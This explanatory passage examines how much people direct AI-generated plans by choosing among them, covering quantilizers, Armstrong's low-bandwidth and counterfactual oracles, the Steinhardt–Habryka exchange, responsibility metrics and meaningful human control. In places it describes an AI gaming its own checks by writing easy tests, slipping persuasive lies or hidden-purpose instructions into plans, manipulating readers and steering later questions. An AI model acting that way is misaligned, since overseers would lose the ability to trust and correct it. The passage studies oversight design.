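Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training, is more hopeful about human choice. In 2022 he argued against Yudkowsky that in practically every field of research and development, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it. If so, people could use an AI's plans without being able to invent them. Taylor et al. (2016) give a plausible example. If researchers asked an AI for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease, they might approve one that involves renting computing power. They could judge that step without knowing what the cure will be.

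### What ten proposals can and can't do

Suppose that one in 2^20 of the AI's plans is safe, or about one in a million, and that a perfect selector looks at ten of them. The chance that at least one is safe is

1 − (1 − 2^−20)^10 ≈ 10/2^20

which is about once in 100,000 tries. The selector's skill is wasted on the other lists, except for refusing them all. To have an even chance of seeing one safe plan, the selector would have to look at about 730,000.

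| Share of the AI's plans that are safe | Chance that ten proposals include a safe one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 2^20 | 0.001% |

If catastrophic plans are very rare among the AI's proposals, the risk stays low when a human chooses from a short list. The chosen plan can be catastrophic only if at least one of the k proposals is. If each proposal is catastrophic with probability p, the chance that the list contains a catastrophic plan is at most k × p. This limit holds however the human chooses, even if the plans share faults or the human prefers the most dangerous one. For example, if one plan in a billion is catastrophic, choosing among ten raises the risk to at most one in 100 million.

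Choosing from ten proposals can make any kind of outcome, good or bad, at most ten times as likely. A few bits of human selection therefore can't make the chosen plan likely to be safe if the AI almost never produces safe plans, or likely to be dangerous if it almost always does. In both cases, the AI's output largely determines the risk, which supports the argument that most of what matters happens before the person chooses. A person who may refuse every plan has more protection than this, but refusing them all doesn't produce a cure for cancer.

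The limit is not reassuring when the AI itself chooses from a long list. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 8.6 billion plans can make a one-in-a-billion catastrophe almost certain if catastrophic plans score best.

### Choosing at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, used a similar limit to design an AI that optimizes less strongly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her *quantilizers* with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. The usual idealized agent takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do, and ranks the actions by expected score. It then draws one at random from the top fraction q.

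*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact definition. If P(x) is the probability of action x in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability is

- P(x)/q for an action that scores above the threshold,
- zero for an action below it, and
- a share of whatever probability remains for actions exactly at the threshold, in proportion to P(x).

Suppose that people would choose plan A 5 percent of the time, plan B 20 percent and plan C 75 percent, and that A scores highest and C lowest. With q = 10 percent, the quantilizer picks A half the time and B half the time, while a maximizer always picks A. If A scores well only because of a mistake in the score, the quantilizer picks it ten times as often as people would, but half as often as the maximizer.

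A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution, so the probability of a catastrophe rises by at most the same factor. If one in a million human plans is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent produces a catastrophic plan at most once in 10,000 draws. If it offers a person four plans and the person picks one, the chosen plan is catastrophic at most once in 2,500 times. Best-of-k selection has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/k.

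*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap, but someone who selects as hard as possible by a faulty standard might end up choosing only among bad apples.

The guarantee limits how much a quantilizer can achieve. Drawing from the top share q of plans amounts to log2(1/q) bits of selection. If one in a million of the plans people would write is catastrophic, the guaranteed limit on the risk of catastrophe reaches 100 percent at about 20 bits, and beyond that it guarantees nothing. If people would write a working plan for a cancer cure only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer would need nearly 30 bits to find one reliably. That plan might still be safe, depending on whether the plans that work are also the catastrophic ones, which is what Bensinger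 and his critics disagree about.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions come from. A language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate, but it may sometimes produce plans that no human would write. Testing the system with weak optimization might not reveal the problem, because some failures of selecting by an imperfect measure tend to appear only under strong optimization. *Embedded Agency* notes that failures involving an adversary are especially hard to observe early.

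*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limited optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts an AI's planning even where planning is harmless. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an AI for planning. The AI then learns only from each step's near-term results and an overseer's approval of that step.

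The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kept language-model agents from cheating over several steps. In one, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. An agent judged on the final result benefits from writing easy tests, but it loses that benefit if an overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them. Human judgment has more influence here than in picking a finished program, because it changes what the agent learns to search for. However, the overseer still has to recognize a bad step.

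### A hundred thousand years of reading

The comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* include an exchange about whether people could get safe plans from an AI that almost never produces them. It was mainly between Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where it took place. *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* collects Steinhardt's comments and many of the replies.

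Steinhardt didn't see why it mattered whether one in a hundred plans was good or one in ten billion. He argued that if one had a reliable way to tell good plans from bad ones, one could attach an optimizer to it and search for the good ones. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and 33 in the second, which he didn't consider a difference in kind.

Habryka asked how this would work if judging a plan meant sitting down and thinking about its consequences for ten hours. Steinhardt suggested preference training. Habryka answered that if one plan in 10^8 were good, a reviewer would need about 100,000 years to find the first one. Until then, the reward model would have only rejections to learn from. (One in 10^8 is 27 bits. At the full 33 bits, the wait would be more than 11 million years.)

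Steinhardt replied that the reviewer could compare plans. A simulated robot learning to do a backflip would almost never succeed by chance, so it can't learn by waiting for a success. But a person can say which of two failed attempts looks more like a backflip, and training can use those comparisons to improve later attempts. Reviewers could also mark which part of a plan was unacceptable, and a sophisticated AI could predict their verdicts without having seen an approved example. Steinhardt agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic. He thought there was an even chance that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits.

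That much reviewing would be expensive but possible. If each comparison provides 0.19 bits, as in the earlier estimate for human raters, and takes 20 hours, 100 full-time reviewers would need about half a year to collect 1,000 bits and about 53 years to collect 100,000.

Habryka accepted that comparisons help, but thought they changed the problem and that the reviewing would still take too long. He also suspected that an AI proposes dangerous plans for a structural reason. A Go program that loses 99.999 percent of its games against an expert program is only about 17 bits of selection away from winning every time, yet nobody can turn it into a strong player just by picking out its wins. For some problems, such as reversing the scrambling functions used in cryptography, checking an answer is easy but finding one is practically impossible. Steinhardt replied that he claimed only that most problems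 of the kind found in machine learning can be solved this way, and that worst-case arguments had wrongly predicted that neural networks would fail.

Habryka had also pointed out that building an AI that drives safely or breaks into computers was hard, even though anyone can tell whether a self-driving car has crashed or an AI has broken in. AI has become much better at both since that exchange in 2022, which favours Steinhardt's general point. But a crash or a break-in is usually obvious soon after it happens, so developers can collect a lot of feedback. The harm from an ambitious plan may appear only when it is too late to learn from it.

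Comparisons also help only if they lead towards plans that are safe, not just safe-looking. Preference training has already made language models' wrong answers more convincing to the people who judged them. Similarly, a reviewer who repeatedly prefers the less alarming of two plans may end up with one whose dangers are hard to notice.

### Letting the AI choose from a human's list

Stuart Armstrong objected to bits as a measure of how good a solution is, but he has used them to limit an AI's influence. His *low-bandwidth oracle* swaps the roles of generator and selector, so people write a short list of possible answers beforehand and the AI may only pick one.

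A plan of 1,000 words contains about 4,000 bits of information, enough to include a persuasive lie or instructions with a hidden purpose. An AI that picks one of eight answers passes on at most 3 bits. It can't insert an idea that isn't on the list, so if people have made sure that all eight answers are acceptable to follow, the worst a hostile AI can do is pick the least useful one.

The design works best when people can list candidates that include the right answer but can't tell which one is right. A chemist might list 1,024 known compounds and ask the AI which to test first. The answer provides at most 10 bits of information, but it could save years of laboratory work. But this method can't find a cure that nobody has thought of, and if the list were made up of whole plans, it would already have to include one that was safe and successful.

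Small amounts of influence can also add up. A thousand questions with 1,024 possible answers each can transmit up to 10,000 bits in total, and an AI with long-term goals could use early answers to influence which questions people ask later. Armstrong therefore treats each question as a separate episode and rewards the AI only for what happens during that episode. This removes the incentive to plan across questions, if training produces an AI whose goals don't extend beyond the current episode.

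His other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, allows longer answers but removes the reward for influencing the reader. A random device sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic check scores only these hidden answers. For example, the AI might predict next month's steel price, and when nobody sees the prediction, a program later compares it with the real price. Manipulating a reader can't improve the score, because no one reads the answers that are scored. The method suits forecasts better than plans, since nobody can score a plan for curing cancer unless someone carries it out.

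### How common safe plans are, and who can recognize them

When reviewers can keep asking for plans until they approve one, the chance that the approved plan is safe depends on what share of the AI's plans are safe and how often they approve a dangerous one. The table shows this chance, assuming reviewers never reject a safe plan.

| Share of the AI's plans that are safe | Reviewers approve 1 in 10 dangerous plans | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
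|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99.9% | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 2^20 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 49% |

Bensinger's argument concerns the rows and Christiano's concerns the columns, so both could be right. If only one plan in a million is safe, checking a plan may be far easier than writing one and still not be reliable enough. JBlack, another participant in the LessWrong exchange, gave a more extreme example. If there are 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, a reviewer who wrongly approves one in a million harmful plans will approve 10^44 of them for each good one.

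Steinhardt objected that a reviewer's error rate isn't fixed. Someone who wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 128 supplies at most 7 bits against danger in one review, but can supply many more by checking again or using other sources of information. JBlack replied that repeated checks aren't independent, and guessed that the number needed would grow faster than the complexity of the plans. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, which means they supplied only about 0.2 bits per review. Specialists spending ten hours on a plan would surely do better, but no experiment comes close to showing an error rate of one in a million on plans of this kind.

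Nobody has a good measurement of the share of safe plans either. Most current requests to AI systems are modest enough that a random successful answer would do little harm, and the worry is about far more ambitious goals. People could try to avoid the bottom row by splitting an ambitious goal into modest requests, such as asking for one molecule at a time and testing each in a laboratory. Bensinger would probably reply that somebody still has to plan how the pieces fit together, and that people who can't do this themselves will have to ask the AI for that plan too.

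## When is a human-AI team human-directed?

A reviewer who can't tell safe plans from dangerous ones directs very little by approving a plan, but it is harder to say what a person must do to direct the result. The argument that the AI does most of the optimizing relies on its contested premise that whoever or whatever supplies most of the optimization directs the result. Engineers, philosophers and lawmakers have used other standards, and the same team can count as human-directed under one standard but not another.

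### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a team's behaviour one can't predict from the machine's part of the work. Let Y be everything the automation contributes, including its readings, its analysis and its recommendation, and let Z be the action the team takes. Then

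human responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the action, which is an onlooker's uncertainty about it in bits. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows Y, and under the model's assumptions all of it comes from the person. The score is 0 if the automation's output determines the action, and 1 if knowing that output doesn't help to predict the action. "Responsibility" here means a share in causing the outcome, not blame.

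Suppose a program recommends accepting half of all brackets and rejecting the other half. An engineer follows it 95 percent of the time and departs from both kinds of recommendation equally often. The onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the recommendation is known, what remains is

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 × log2 0.95 − 0.05 × log2 0.05 = 0.29 bits

so the engineer's responsibility is 0.29. This is well above 5 percent because the onlooker can't tell which recommendations the engineer will overturn. An engineer who follows the program 99 percent of the time scores 0.08.

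Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the decision to attack to a human operator, who also has some independent information. If the operator is perfectly rational and wants the same results as the designers, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as good. They conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, and that a general policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading.

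The share rises again when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator can no longer rely on recommendations that reflect the designers' priorities. Even with a machine three times as good, the share can rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

Real operators aren't perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green signal. The signal came from either a good system, which was right 87 percent of the time, or a poor one, which was right 69 percent of the time. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the rest.

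| Student's own accuracy | Signal | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when poor judges had a good signal. Those students' share was almost four times what was predicted, and they would have done better by following the signal every time. A second experiment, with 30 students, gave similar results, with a measured share of 43 percent. More human influence on a result can therefore make it worse.

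### What the score misses

An engineer who ignores the program and flips a coin scores 1, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. A colleague who inspects every bracket carefully and happens to agree with the program each time scores 0, the same as someone who approves everything unread. The score measures influence, but not competence. It also doesn't measure counterfactual control, which the careful colleague has because they would have refused a bad recommendation.

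The score can also count the engineer's goals as the program's contribution. Suppose the program returns the same four brackets every time, and an onlooker can't guess which one the engineer will pick. All the uncertainty is then about the pick, so the engineer scores 1, even though the search did nearly all the optimizing. Now suppose the engineer enters requirements for 1,000 jobs, each leading to a different list of four. H(Z) rises to about 12 bits while H(Z|Y) stays at 2, so the score drops to 0.17. The extra 10 bits came from the engineer's requirements, but they count as the program's because they appear in its output. Xie and colleagues' measure has the opposite fault, since it counts the prompt as the human's contribution but leaves out the pick.

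*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly solves the problem with two scores for a single past decision. The first compares the beliefs a rational person would form from all the evidence with the beliefs they would form from the system's information alone and from their own information alone. If the two sources separately support the same beliefs, the person scores 0.5. The careful colleague can therefore get 0.5, while somebody who looked at nothing gets 0. The second score rates how reasonable the action was given the evidence, so the coin-flipper does badly whenever the coin picks the worse action. But an investigator has to reconstruct what the person knew, and neither score depends on how the person would have handled a different recommendation.

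A low score can also clash with ordinary ideas of responsibility. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where an operator flushes a milk tank with detergent when a sensor indicates it is empty. The sensor's alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time. Even when the operator suspects the tank still holds milk, flushing it costs about 11 shekels on average in spoiled milk and detergent, while climbing up to check costs about 750 in lost production. A rational operator therefore always follows the alert and has a responsibility score of zero.

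The researchers then described a false alert that had cost 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible. In the story, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours, so one call would have saved the milk. Douer and colleagues compare the managers' judgment to the common tendency to blame people for what their circumstances made them do. But the calculation allowed the operator only to flush the tank or go and check it, so it left out the option the managers had in mind.

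People's sense of responsibility doesn't rise steadily with the number of options either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, while an AI left them one, two, four or six actions to choose from. After a final emergency in which every available action led to a crash, those with one action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, although a choice among six can supply 2.6 bits and a choice between two only 1. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" to keep people feeling responsible.

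*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. On this test, nobody supervising the drone was responsible for the last crash. An engineer with a veto, however, is responsible for every bad bracket that gets used, including those with faults that no inspection could have revealed. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) avoids this by also considering what each party knew.

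### Responding to a person's reasons

Another standard depends less on how much a person contributes than on whether the result would change if the person had different reasons. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being present isn't enough, since a person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

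- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Getting the right result isn't enough for tracking. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

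This account reverses the scores of the coin-flipper and the careful colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people who knowingly settle a matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. The coin-flipper may therefore satisfy tracing, but fails tracking because a coin doesn't respond to reasons. The careful colleague can satisfy both, despite never changing a decision.

Neither condition requires a person to supply most of the optimization, or even to be there when the system acts. A program that supplies 31 of 33 bits can be under an engineer's control if different requirements would have led it to a suitably different bracket. Control in this sense doesn't make the results good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it.

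Tracing also helps determine who is responsible for a list of options. In one thought experiment, a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. Jim chooses, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven follow the philosopher Frances Kamm in tracing responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice. A bracket program can't take responsibility for its list as the captain can, so someone has to understand how it makes the list. There may be no such person. The programmers may know the program's weaknesses but assume that engineers will check its designs, while the engineers accept that job but overestimate the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of weapons and the commanders who use them.

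Later writers have asked which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that it should track good reasons rather than whatever motivates the user. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, replies with the case of a gambler who plans to gamble away a child's college fund and tells a self-driving car to go to a casino. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. The user's actual reasons seem more relevant to the question of who directs a team, because people can direct a project badly.

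A system can also track some of a person's reasons but not others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may respond perfectly to immediate intentions, such as sending this draft now, while failing to respond to more distant ones. For example, a writing assistant might follow every instruction exactly while the article drifts from what its author set out to argue.

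Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often don't single out one option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. Two brackets can be like this if one is lighter and the other is easier to clean. A program that tracks the engineer's reasons perfectly still has no basis for choosing between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people settle such cases by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. If that's right, the engineer's pick from a short list matters most when existing reasons don't decide between the options, because if a program picked instead, no person would have made that commitment.

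It is also unclear whether the original account allows for degrees of control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research and treats control as a continuum. A continuum suits design work too, since a bracket may closely follow the engineer's wishes about weight but hardly reflect those about cleaning. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracing to writing with AI. Its test is whether the person directing the work understood the text and endorses it as their own. By that standard, someone could direct an essay while writing few of its words, but they would have to understand it.

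### How two institutions treat choosing

The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI-generated works concluded that choosing one output doesn't make the user its author. It also concluded that prompts alone didn't give users of the generators then available enough control to count as authors. It compared revising a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Copyright can still protect a creative arrangement of several outputs or sufficiently creative changes to a single one.

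In Gwern's illustration, this means that none of the bits from rounds of picking (up to 20) would count, while the 2.1 bits from repainting one patch might. The Office asks who determined the expression in a work, which is a narrower question than who directed it.

European law focuses more on whether people can intervene. The EU's data protection rules give people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expect institutions to comply by adding a person who relies largely on the system's output and will probably contribute very little to the decision.

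Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article sets no minimum share of decisions that overseers must influence, and an overseer could have all these abilities and never use them. The rule was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

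### Four criteria applied to three teams

Three examples of human-AI teams are an engineer who enters requirements and picks one of the four best brackets a program proposes, a Picbreeder user who breeds a picture over 20 rounds, and an employee who approves every recommendation from their employer's AI system without reading it.

| Does the person direct the result, judged by... | One pick from four | Long iterative session | Rubber stamp |
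|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bits | No: 2 bits of 33 | Depends on the baseline | No: 0 bits |
| Goal-setting | Yes, if the requirements cover what matters | Only partly: the aim may change along the way | No: the employer set the goal |
| Veto | Yes, if the engineer can recognize a bad bracket | Yes, in every round | Only formally |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes, for the requirements and visible features | Yes, for each round's tastes, but less for a fixed plan | No |

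Measured by share of bits, the engineer is close to the employee, even though the engineer's wishes shaped the bracket and the employee had no such influence. The measure doesn't settle the case of the Picbreeder user, because that user's choices contribute a lot when the baseline is random picking and very little when it is random coloured points.

Judging human direction by who sets the goal favours the engineer but gives the Picbreeder user too little credit, since the users who bred the skull weren't aiming for one. All three people have a veto, so it doesn't distinguish them unless we also ask whether they know enough to use it and whether they do use it. By that test, the employee has formal authority but no real authority.

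Responsiveness to reasons fits the meaning of "human-directed" best, because a person's goals and judgment govern a result if the result would change when they did. On this criterion the contested premise is false as a general rule, since a program can do most of the optimizing and still follow the engineer's wishes. The count of bits is still useful as a limit, because anything the engineer leaves out of the requirements can affect the result only through the final choice among the four proposals, which conveys at most 2 bits, or through a refusal of all four.

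The employee's team may still be human-directed, but by the employer. The system can meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions if it responds to the employer's reasons and somebody at the firm understands it well enough to answer for it. The employee's approval would then add nothing to the firm's control.

Responsiveness is harder to calculate than a share of bits, but researchers can test it by changing the instructions or planting proposals that a person has good reason to refuse, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.
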